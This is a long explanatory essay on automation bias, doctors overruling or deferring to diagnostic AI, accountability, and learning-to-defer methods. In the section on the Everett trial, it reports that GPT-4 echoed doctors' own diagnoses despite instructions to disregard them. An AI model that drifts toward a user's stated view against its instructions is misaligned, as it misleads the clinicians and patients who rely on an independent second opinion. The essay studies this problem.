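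The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. Agreement rates look the same in both cases. Patients' mortality didn't change, which is somewhat reassuring, but mortality is too crude a measure to reveal a modest number of missed clots or false positives.

### Following wrong advice

Researchers test whether professionals still check AI advice by planting errors in it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

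| Experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. When the suggestion was correct, all three groups still got nearly a fifth of the mammograms wrong (middle column). Because the same people rejected some good suggestions and accepted most of the bad ones, it would be misleading to say they simply trusted the AI too much or too little.

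Automation bias is following a machine's advice when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. Qazi and colleagues tested whether training prevents it, in a trial titled *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

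Despite twenty hours of training, physicians who received some flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose recommendations were error-free. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three altered cases, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

The trial doesn't show how much of that loss was automation bias, though, because every physician had access to ChatGPT. Those given flawed recommendations received three pieces of bad advice and also missed three pieces of good advice. Without a group that worked unaided, we can't tell whether the bad advice made them perform worse than they normally would or whether they only lacked the benefit of good advice.

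In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained physicians received recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic light for each case, based on three other language models' ratings of the recommendation's accuracy. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The traffic light may have prompted them to think harder, as the researchers intended, but they could also have improved simply by following the other models' ratings.

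Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would use evidence that an AI was wrong. In two online experiments, 223 people who said they were doctors treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as not very sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. After each decision, the doctor learned whether the patient had recovered.

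In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered, whether or not they were labelled "highly sensitive". The doctors treated 89% of the patients with that label and 56% of the others. They afterwards rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, giving it 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. The correct answer was 50 for both groups.

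Because the doctors followed the labels, they did not see some of the evidence against the labels. A typical doctor treated 89% of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, which left only about three untreated, too few to learn how such patients did without the drug. In the other group, the typical doctor left about 13 untreated, and the average estimate for that group was almost exactly right.

The second experiment shows that a lack of evidence isn't the whole explanation. This time 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so its true effectiveness was 0. The doctors treated only 37% of the "not very sensitive" patients, so they saw plenty of untreated patients recover. They still rated the drug's effectiveness at 47 for that group and 68 for the other.

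Feedback alone may not solve the problem. The doctors had immediate feedback on every patient, far more than most get at work. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the labels could have been reasonable at first, since the doctors knew nothing else about the disease and probably assumed that someone had tested the AI. But that justification gets weaker with every patient, and it doesn't explain why the doctors thought a useless drug worked.

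Better AI may make errors harder to catch. Gérard Cachon, an operations researcher at the Wharton School, points out that when an AI is nearly always right, an employee who checks its work carefully will rarely find an error, so an employer has to offer more and more to keep the employee checking. If one output in 500 is wrong, someone who checks 20 a day will find an error about once every 25 working days.

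### Who should judge first?

If seeing the AI's answer pulls doctors towards it, they could commit to their own answer first. Two 2026 trials tested this, and neither found that it improved accuracy overall.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a disappointing 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians. Everett, Bunning and colleagues thought a better procedure would help. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, they instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case separately from the doctor, then set out where the two agreed and disagreed, criticise each diagnosis and invite discussion.

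Of the seventy doctors in the study, some saw the AI's analysis first, and others wrote down their own answers before consulting it. Those unaided answers scored 75%, which rose to 82% after the doctors consulted the AI. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Neither group did better than the AI alone, which averaged 87%.

The three-point difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. Doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, although the true difference could be as small as one point. Among doctors who answered first, the AI's advice improved these decisions in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

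One likely reason is that the doctor's answer influenced the AI. The doctors who went first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of these cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first, even though the AI had instructions to disregard the doctor's answer. A hospital could avoid the problem by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer, and showing the doctor the analysis only after they have answered.

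Everett and colleagues credit the new procedure for the improvement over 2024, because the written cases and scoring were the same and the AI alone did about as well in both trials. That is plausible, but their doctors were also more familiar with the technology. Only 8% had never used such a tool, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

The second trial tested what happens when an AI breaks down. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 heartbeat recordings as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them all that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

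Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first ten recordings to 58% in the last ten. Half of them had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and the accuracy of those initial answers stayed about the same throughout. Many gave the right answer at first and then changed it. In the last ten recordings, final accuracy was 52% for those who answered first and 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

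The participants seem to have blamed themselves for the disagreements. Among those who judged first, confidence in their initial answers fell sooner than trust in the AI, although the AI was the one getting worse. After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed, 18 said they had noticed it.

The final set of recordings was unrealistic. The researchers had paired each sound with a picture of a different heartbeat, as an extra clue that something was wrong, and a hospital is unlikely to keep an AI that is wrong every time. The earlier recordings are more realistic. In the first ten, when the AI worked well, participants did worse than the AI alone because they sometimes overrode it. Once its accuracy had dropped to 60%, they followed it too often and again did worse with it than without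 it.

Asking for the professional's answer first still has one clear advantage, because it records what the person would have decided without the AI. A hospital needs this record to keep the kind of tally Meehl recommended. Schlicker and colleagues needed the initial answers to show that participants had often been right before they changed their minds.

### Scores that admissions officers hardly noticed

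Doctors in these experiments changed their judgements too much or too little in response to advice, while admissions officers at a selective American university barely changed theirs. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports a field experiment with 19,545 applications in 2022. Researchers built two models that used the university's past decisions to predict how likely it was to admit each applicant. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave different 1-to-10 scores to 73% of applicants. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers saw.

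If the officers had relied heavily on the score, applicants who happened to get the higher of their two scores would have been clearly more likely to get in. Their chance of admission was only 0.4 percentage points higher, which could be luck. The data rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point, but even one point would have raised an applicant's chances by about a quarter, because only about 4% of these applicants got in.

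The experiment can't show whether the officers ignored the scores or used them but treated a gap of a point or two as unimportant. The university had presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, and unlike the bail scores in Kentucky, it came with no recommendation or threshold. No one can say whether the officers were right to react so little, because a university weighs many aims when it chooses a class and no later outcome shows which decisions were correct. The result does show that automation bias isn't inevitable when experienced people have a full file to read and permission to disagree.

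### Sharing out the mammograms

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening used AI to decide how much human attention each case received. In ordinary screening in Sweden, two radiologists read every mammogram. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to ordinary screening or to screening with AI.

In the AI group, the software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 9 or less, and two read each one that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images. Radiologists made the final decision on whether to call a woman back for further tests.

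In one trial, screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and caused no more false alarms. Doctors diagnosed the remaining cancers between screening rounds. These were 12% less common in the AI group, although that difference could be due to chance. In earlier results from the trial, the procedure cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and a procedure that finds more of these will seem more sensitive without helping anyone. Fewer cancers appearing between screenings would be better evidence that the AI was catching dangerous tumours early. The trial's results suggest that it was, but don't establish it.

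The procedure avoided some of the difficulties in the experiments. Radiologists didn't have to settle every disagreement with the AI, because much of its contribution came from sending the riskiest images to a second reader. But they did see its scores and marks, so the trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from sharing out the work and how much from the advice. It shows that radiologists did better with AI than without it, but not whether they did better than the AI would have done alone, because there was no group in which only the AI read the mammograms.

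## Whether a human should keep the final say over a more accurate AI

In the Swedish trial, radiologists kept the final decision about every woman. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026 that giving doctors the final decision will soon make some kinds of care worse. He wrote the essay with the research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, the investor Vinod Khosla and Khosla's son Neal, who runs a healthcare company.

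Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) sets out their case in detail. The four think language models already do better than doctors at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing some chronic diseases. They expect AI to be ready to do such work without a doctor in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. They don't claim this for surgery, childbirth or other physical procedures. Reduced to its steps, the argument is:

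1. On some cognitive tasks, AI alone does better than doctors alone, or soon will.
2. Where that is true, AI alone also does better than doctors who use AI and can overrule it.
3. Patients should get whichever arrangement produces the best results.
4. On those tasks, therefore, doctors should not be able to overrule the AI.

Vinod Khosla has investments in OpenAI and in Curai Health, the online primary-care company that Neal Khosla runs, so both men could profit if regulators accepted this conclusion. Their main opponent, the American Medical Association (AMA), represents doctors who could lose work. These interests are a reason to check the evidence carefully, but they don't make either side wrong.

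### Simulated patients

The most striking evidence for the first premise appeared in *Science* two months after the essay. In Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), one language model plays a panel of five doctors. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese account of the research, describes their jobs. One keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses, and another picks up to three tests per round. A third looks for evidence against the panel's current view. A fourth watches the cost, and the fifth checks the reasoning for contradictions.

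In *SDBench*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues gave the system a short case summary that didn't reveal the diagnosis. The system then asked questions and ordered tests until it gave a final diagnosis. A "gatekeeper" answered from the full case record, and made up a realistic test result if the record didn't contain one. A judge then scored the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as correct.

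Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, was right on 83% of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians were right 22% of the time from memory and 36% with textbooks and online references. On a set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%.

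Letting physicians look things up narrowed the AI's 61-point lead by 14 points. The *JAMA* essay had relied on an earlier test of MAI-DxO, in which physicians worked without colleagues, books or the internet and the system was right about four times as often. Those conditions accounted for some of its lead. The later comparison was still with general physicians working alone, while a real hospital would probably send a baffling case to a specialist or a team. The emergency cases are a fairer test of generalists, and the AI's 33-point lead there is hard to explain away.

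Unlike the court records in the bail studies, simulations have no selective labels problem, because everyone gets the same patients and the right answer is known for all of them. They are good evidence that a system can reason from a case record to a diagnosis, but weaker evidence that it can examine a patient and decide what to record, because someone has already done that work. They also don't measure whether patients get better. Microsoft compared MAI-DxO with physicians working alone, so the scores have no bearing on the second premise, which concerns physicians who supervise an AI.

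The essay's other evidence has similar strengths and limits. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 internal medicine physicians who worked on 302 of them. In 159 simulated consultations, physicians rated Google's AMIE system favourably 97% of the time for drawing out a patient's complaints, and human doctors 50% of the time.

Some results are less favourable to AI. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that Arya Rao and colleagues found language models accurate on final diagnoses but worse at listing the possibilities a doctor should consider before reaching one. The *JAMA* essay acknowledges a few recent studies in which physicians did as well as AI or better, including on cases with unusual features, where a patient would most want someone to catch the AI's mistake.

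### Real patients

The physician Robert Wachter accepts that AI will often beat doctors when someone gives it a curated set of facts. The dispute is over whether patients can supply those facts themselves. Wachter cited a 2026 Oxford study in which AI made much worse diagnoses when laypeople described a case to it than when it received a written clinical summary.

In a reply that Wachter (2026) published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Emanuel and Baker-Butler point out that the laypeople in the study were passing on somebody else's symptoms. The case notes might describe the worst headache of a person's life, and the participant would tell the AI about a "bad headache". Someone who actually had that headache would be unlikely to put it so mildly. This is a fair criticism of the study, but real patients also play down symptoms or leave them out, so an AI wouldn't necessarily get the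 full story from them.

Their best evidence is a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real visits to an online clinic. An AI questioned each patient in a structured chat and recommended treatment. A physician with access to the recommendation then saw the patient and decided what to do. Reviewers rated the AI's recommendations higher than the physicians' decisions. This study comes much closer than MAI-DxO to testing the second premise, because the physicians could use or reject the AI's advice.

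Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* explains why the result is narrower than it sounds. The patients had simple complaints, mostly respiratory or urinary. In 21% of cases, the AI wasn't confident enough to recommend anything. The experienced physicians who rated the recommendations weren't blinded, so they could have favoured one source over the other. The treating physicians had access to the AI's recommendations but may not have read them. The study supports letting an AI handle simple complaints when it is confident, provided that somebody else treats the remaining fifth of patients.

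In a 2023 randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with help from a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those receiving ordinary care. The AI may have done better because it adjusted doses more often, rather than because it judged them better. Either way, patients benefit from reaching the right dose sooner. It also helped that the target was a number nobody disputed.

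Comparable evidence doesn't exist yet for diagnosis in hospitals. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians working independently. The study won't compare the AI with doctors who have its help. Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, quotes the physician Eric Topol as saying that the case for AI alone "remains unproven". Emanuel agrees that few studies have taken place in real clinics, and attributes this to a lack of rules on approval, liability and payment.

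### How a second opinion can add errors

The essay bases its second premise on the pooled human-AI experiments, which found that pairs did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate than the human. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies with a similar result. Emanuel's explanation is that doctors who correct an AI also introduce mistakes, and that as the AI improves, a larger share of their changes will be mistakes.

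The arithmetic bears this out. Let e be the share of cases the AI gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the doctor corrects, and w the share of the AI's right answers that the doctor changes to wrong ones. Letting the doctor overrule the AI reduces the number of errors only if:

e × c > (1 − e) × w

Suppose a doctor corrects half of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides only 1% of its correct answers. The table shows the results for 10,000 patients.

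| AI's error rate | Errors by the AI alone | Corrected by the doctor | Added by the doctor | Errors in the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 90 | 590 |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 99 | 149 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 5 | 100 | 105 |

The same doctor helps greatly when the AI has a 10% error rate but does more harm than good when the rate is 1%. The break-even point changes if some errors are more serious than others. In the bottom row, the doctor does more good than harm only if each error they correct is at least 20 times as bad as each error they add. That could be true if the doctor stops fatal drug doses and adds unnecessary blood tests.

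The formula doesn't include the doctor's accuracy when working alone. A doctor who is much less accurate than the AI could still improve on it by overruling it only with a very good reason. So the second premise doesn't follow from the first. It depends on how doctors use their power to overrule, and could be true in some clinics but not others.

MAI-DxO was wrong on 17% of the complex cases. A doctor who corrected half of those errors would still do net harm if they also overturned more than about 10% of its correct answers. The doctors who examined images of Barrett's oesophagus disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16% of cases. That was a different task, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that doctors could easily exceed the 10% limit.

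The *JAMA* essay compares medicine with chess, but the comparison supports its argument less than it first appears to. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and an unaided person last beat an unaided computer in 2005. Yet according to the essay, it was 2017 by the time AI alone had overtaken the best teams of people and computers. If those dates are right, people may have kept improving on the computer's play for years after they could no longer win alone. Medicine might have a similar period, and nobody knows how long it would last.

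### Losing the skill to disagree

The balance could also shift because doctors get worse. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopy. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study doesn't prove that the AI caused the fall, because the two groups contained different patients and something else at the centres may have changed. But a drop of six points in a few months is large enough to take seriously.

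Both sides use doctors' loss of skill as an argument. Emanuel and the Khoslas expect it to make doctors worse supervisors, which they see as a further reason to remove them. Others worry about depending on a machine that may sometimes be unavailable. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Eric Poon of Duke Health as saying that "everybody is uncomfortable" when the AI is down. Emanuel concedes that hospitals will need doctors who can work without AI during power cuts and cyberattacks.

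Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System, is less worried. Chehade once feared that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen if a complication arose. Fifteen or twenty years later, Chehade says they don't need to, because surgeons can handle many of those complications with the newer methods too. The example is encouraging about the long run, but less reassuring for patients who had complications before those methods were good enough.

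Keeping the final say wouldn't preserve a doctor's skill. The Polish doctors made their own decisions throughout but apparently still lost some of their ability to find growths unaided. Practice would preserve that skill, for example if doctors handled a share of cases without the AI. If the AI is better, the patients in those cases would get slightly worse care so that later patients had a doctor who could cope in an emergency. A hospital should tell those patients about this trade-off and ask for their agreement.

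### Who answers for the decision

In June 2026 the AMA adopted a policy that AI should assist doctors and not decide on its own, and that a physician should oversee any use of it in patient care. In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026), the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, asks whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Many people wouldn't, but they might if they learned that the model gave them a better chance of survival, and Whyte didn't ask about that case.

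Whyte also argues that practising medicine involves more than performing diagnostic tests. Wachter makes a similar point by comparing doctors to doormen, whose less obvious services people may notice only after a machine has replaced them. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that doormen don't kill anyone, whereas doctors get about 12 million diagnoses wrong every year. Neither side fully answers the other. A doctor can examine, explain and comfort without having the power to overrule a diagnosis, so Wachter's comparison is a good reason to keep doctors involved but doesn't establish that they should have the final say.

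Hospitals already answer for decisions that no manager approved. This weakens the argument that a human needs the final say so that somebody is responsible when a patient is harmed, although that argument looks better than the previous one. A hospital checks a doctor's qualifications, looks into complaints and can stop the doctor from practising there, but it doesn't countersign every prescription. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration published a discussion paper on assessing some medical AI much as physicians are evaluated.

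Suppose a hospital lets an AI set insulin doses. The head of the diabetes service chose the system, set a maximum dose, reviews the results every month and can switch the system off. If a patient collapses after a wrong dose, the head of the service can find out what happened, explain it to the family and change the limit for everyone. Suppose instead that a junior doctor must approve several hundred doses, with ten seconds for each. The junior doctor formally has the final say and will probably be blamed for a mistake, but has much less power to prevent the next one.

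So accountability doesn't require a doctor to control each decision, but it does require more than a manager who is responsible for the policy. A review of average results would not have helped any of the Dutch parents whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud. They needed an appeal, like the one Dawid suggested for courts, in which someone could reverse a particular decision. In a hospital the patient would start the appeal, so it is much narrower than letting doctors override the AI whenever they have doubts.

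The person responsible for the policy also has to want what the patient wants. The AMA opposes letting AI replace a physician's review when insurers decide whether to pay for treatment. Its argument is stronger there than in diagnosis, because an insurer saves money, at least at first, when its system wrongly refuses a claim. Patients therefore have good reason to want someone other than the insurer to review their case, however accurate the insurer says the system is.

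Another reason to supervise an AI's policy closely is that a mistake in a widely used AI affects similar patients at once in every hospital that uses it, whereas a doctor's mistaken belief harms that doctor's patients. Case-by-case review might catch such a fault early, as the workers at the Allegheny hotline did, but a hospital could also find it by checking a random sample of the AI's decisions, which would also measure the AI's error rate.

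### When the rule can read the notes

Meehl's table had no place to enter Professor Glotz's broken leg, so only a person could take it into account. People have lost much of that advantage now that models can read text and images. If a nurse has typed "leg in plaster" anywhere in the notes, a language model can use it, even if nobody foresaw that it would matter.

One of the MAI-DxO cases illustrates the change. A patient had repeated falls, weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and teeth falling out. According to the record, the patient had also had a gastric bypass and rarely ate fruit. MAI-DxO suspected scurvy from this combination and confirmed it with a vitamin C test. A points score for leg weakness would be unlikely to include an item for fruit. GPT-5, an ordinary language model, had the same facts available but concentrated on nerve disease and missed the diagnosis.

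This makes broken-leg cases rarer but also harder to recognise. Staff can see that a planned move isn't one of the items in a 12-item score, but they often can't tell whether a language model's recommendation left the move out or gave it little weight. Their objection therefore shifts from saying that a fact is missing to saying that it was given too little weight. Meehl's argument for ignoring the table depends on the fact being missing. The comparison studies give little reason to trust people over a formula on how much weight a fact should get.

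If Jones is moving to another state next week, the staff can tell the model, which they couldn't do with any earlier formula, and see whether its recommendation changes. They should give it the fact but not their conclusion, because in the trial by Everett and colleagues the AI's list of diagnoses shifted towards what the doctor had already suggested. If the model still recommends a six-month course of therapy that Jones can't attend, it has made a plain error and the staff should overrule it.

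Language models also do not fully fit the definition of mechanical prediction, because many of them can give different answers to the same facts. A hospital can reduce this variation by keeping the same version and settings. But when the supplier replaces the model, the hospital in effect has a new rule, and the old one's track record may no longer apply.

Some facts are unavailable to an AI because nobody has written them down. AMIE and MAI-DxO both now ask questions, so the neurologist Lee Schwamm goes too far in arguing, in The Star's *AI is making doctors answer a question* (2026), that a chatbot can work only with the patient data it receives and can't extract any itself. Chida (2026), in *The Most Important Thing AI Can’t Do in Medicine*, gives a better example of what a person can add. As a medical student, Chida saw a woman with abdominal pain and thought she had irritable bowel syndrome.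 The supervising doctor, who had known the woman for years, noticed that she was looking at the floor, asked what was worrying her, and learned that her sister had just been diagnosed with advanced colon cancer.

A routine question about family history might have brought out the same fact, and reviewers rated AMIE better than doctors at asking about family history. The most likely diagnosis also stayed the same, so the doctor's insight was no reason to overrule it. The insight was valuable because it changed the rest of the visit, which the doctor spent on the woman's fears and the screening she would need in future.

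### Choices that accuracy can't settle

Better inputs don't determine what the system should aim for. Microsoft also tested a version of MAI-DxO that put more weight on saving money. It scored 81% on the complex cases instead of 83%, a difference of about six of the 304 patients, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with. Whether the savings justify the lower accuracy depends on what else the hospital would do with the money, which no measure of diagnostic accuracy includes.

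A woman of 80 with cancer might have to choose between having chemotherapy, which would probably give her a few more months, and going home and feeling better for the time she has. Like Jones with his night job, she could accept every forecast and still reasonably choose either. The *JAMA* essay's third premise, that patients should get the best results, can't guide the choice until someone has decided what counts as best for her.

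The framework that the American Medical Association published in August makes doctors responsible for decisions that reflect each patient's "preferences, and goals". Those preferences belong to the patient, so if the woman can speak for herself, this is an argument for giving her the final say, and her doctor has no more right than the AI to overrule her. An AI could ask what she wants, and might have more time to listen. Her doctor may know her well enough to notice that she is agreeing to chemotherapy only to please her children, which would be a reason to ask her again when they aren't there.

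Patients' wishes can't always settle a decision about their care, because a patient may be unconscious or two patients may need the same intensive-care bed. Someone then has to decide how much weight to give to survival, disability and waiting time. If a hospital lets an AI allocate the bed, its staff make most of that decision beforehand, when they tell the AI what to aim for. They should be able to defend those instructions to both patients' families.

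## Choosing which cases go to a person

A hospital can give doctors the final say on some cases and not others. It can decide in advance which patients a doctor should judge, what the doctor should see first, and how often the doctor may depart from the recommendation. This is useful only if the doctor has something to add. Comparing overall accuracy doesn't show whether that is true, because a doctor can be less accurate than a score and still notice something real that the score leaves out.

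### Testing whether an expert adds anything

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, propose a test that uses pairs of cases with identical recorded facts. Any algorithm that uses only those facts must give both cases the same forecast. If an expert does better than chance at telling their outcomes apart, the expert must be using information that isn't in the recorded facts.

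Jones's clinic could look for pairs of veterans with the same facts on file, where one responded to therapy and the other didn't, and the staff had predicted success for only one. If the staff know nothing beyond the file, they are as likely to have picked the wrong veteran as the right one. If they were right about nine out of ten such pairs, the chance of doing at least that well by luck would be 11 in 1,024, or about 1%.

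The team applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors admitted 86% of them, but only about 42% of all the patients needed urgent treatment, died within 30 days or returned to hospital after being sent home. By that standard, the doctors' decisions were right 55% of the time. A standard tool, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, rates such patients on nine facts, including blood pressure and pulse. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and missed only slightly more of the serious cases.

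Yet the doctors knew something the score didn't include. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical facts, there were 44 in which the two patients had different outcomes and the doctors made different decisions about them. The decisions matched the outcomes in 42 of those 44 pairs. A result that good would happen by chance about once in 18 billion tries. The doctors may have asked about blood thinners, which make bleeding worse and aren't among the nine facts in the score.

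The test assumes that the expert's decision doesn't affect the outcome. That is not quite true here, because admitted patients may be more likely to get an urgent procedure, which would make the doctors look better informed than they were. At these hospitals a different specialist decides on the procedure, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. Exact matches are also rare when a file contains many facts, so the analyst has to pair similar cases and assume that experts treat them in nearly the same way.

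### Groups that look alike to a formula

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, offer a more general method. They sort cases into groups within which no formula of a chosen type can predict who will have the outcome. A group S qualifies if, for every formula f of that type:

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

In a group of cases where a formula can do little better than forecast the average rate, the analyst checks whether the expert's forecasts, Ŷ, vary with the outcomes, Y. If they do, adjusting the group's rate up or down according to the expert's opinion reduces the average squared error by at least 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α. Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and α is a small tolerance.

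In the earlier example, 100 patients have a forecast of 0.75, and the staff would turn away 20, of whom 8 would have responded. If the staff's opinions were worthless, they would accept about 60 of the 75 responders. They actually accept 67. The covariance is therefore 0.67 − 0.60 = 0.07, which guarantees an improvement of about 0.02; the actual improvement is 0.03. If 14 of the 20 would have responded, the covariance is only 0.01 and the guaranteed improvement is 0.0004. With enough cases, the method would detect that knowledge too, although it is far too weak to justify turning anyone away.

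The researchers tried the method on 500 chest X-rays, comparing three radiologists with eight algorithms at detecting a collapsed lung. Neither group was clearly better overall. But all eight algorithms classified the same 148 X-rays as showing a collapse, and the radiologists could distinguish some of the correct classifications from the false alarms. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 really showed a collapse and 42 didn't. One radiologist correctly ruled out a collapse in 18 of the 42 but also missed 17 of the 106.

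So this radiologist had information the algorithms had missed, but giving the radiologist the final say on those X-rays would have prevented 18 false alarms and added 17 missed cases, a trade few hospitals would want. The radiologist's opinion would be more useful as one more input to the forecast. The "correct" answer was the majority view of five other radiologists, so part of this radiologist's apparent skill may be a habit that radiologists share.

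### Referring cases to a person

A system can let the algorithm decide the cases where its estimated chance of error is low and refer the rest to a person, but the person may be no more accurate on those cases. A blurred X-ray, for example, is hard for both. Suppose an algorithm reads 60% of blurred X-rays correctly and a radiologist 55%, while for children's X-rays the figures are 85% and 95%. Referring the least certain cases would send the radiologist the blurred X-rays, which the algorithm reads better, and leave the algorithm the children's X-rays, on which the radiologist would make ten fewer errors per hundred. A hospital that referred only the X-rays on which its algorithms disagreed would likewise have left all 148 X-rays in the collapsed-lung study to the algorithms.

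A better approach, which *Predict Responsibly* (2017) calls "learning to defer", trains the algorithm on the results of the whole system, including the person's decisions on the cases it refers. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, use a classifier to make predictions and a "rejector" to choose whether the classifier or the expert should decide. The rejector has to learn where this particular expert does better than the classifier. In an image-labelling test in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), a system that learned each expert's strengths beat one that referred cases whenever its confidence fell below 50%. However, the researchers had added so much noise that the experts were right less than 45% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of how such a system would perform in hospitals.

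Learning an expert's strengths takes a lot of data. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, point out that existing methods need training cases labelled by every expert, and retraining when the staff changes. Their alternative lists the answers still plausible for a case and sends the case to the expert best at telling them apart. In their tests, it needed up to 91% fewer labels per expert. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) studies how an expert's accuracy can also change over time. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) suggests deferring where past experts consistently made the same decision. Such agreement is easy to find in old records, but it is a poor guide when the experts all made the same mistake.

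Referral also wastes information, because each forecast uses either the formula's inputs or the person's knowledge, but not both. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives a mathematical example, and Jones's clinic could have the same problem. Suppose the formula includes the time of the therapy sessions on offer, and the therapist knows which shifts the patient works. Patients finish the course if the two fit and drop out if they clash. If all the combinations are equally common, the formula and the therapist are each right half the time, so it makes no difference which one the clinic uses. If the clinic asks the therapist for the patient's shift and enters it in the formula, every forecast is right.

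In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) tried referral on the patients with bleeding. They sorted the patients into seven groups that simple formulas couldn't divide further. For each group, they considered admitting everyone, sending everyone home, or leaving the decisions to the doctors. One policy left a single group to the doctors and automated 86% of decisions. The table applies the error rates of this policy and of the doctors to 1,000 patients, of whom 420 need to be in hospital.

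| | Serious cases sent home | Unnecessary admissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors decide everything | 1 | 447 |
| Doctors decide one group | 11 | 311 |

The policy would free a lot of beds, but it catches only 97.4% of serious cases, below the 99% minimum in clinical guidelines. It may also look better than it is, because the team compared 2,187 possible policies on only 724 patients, and with that many policies some will do well by luck. Across all the patients, using the doctors' judgement reduced the squared error from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance.

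### Giving advice only when it is likely to help

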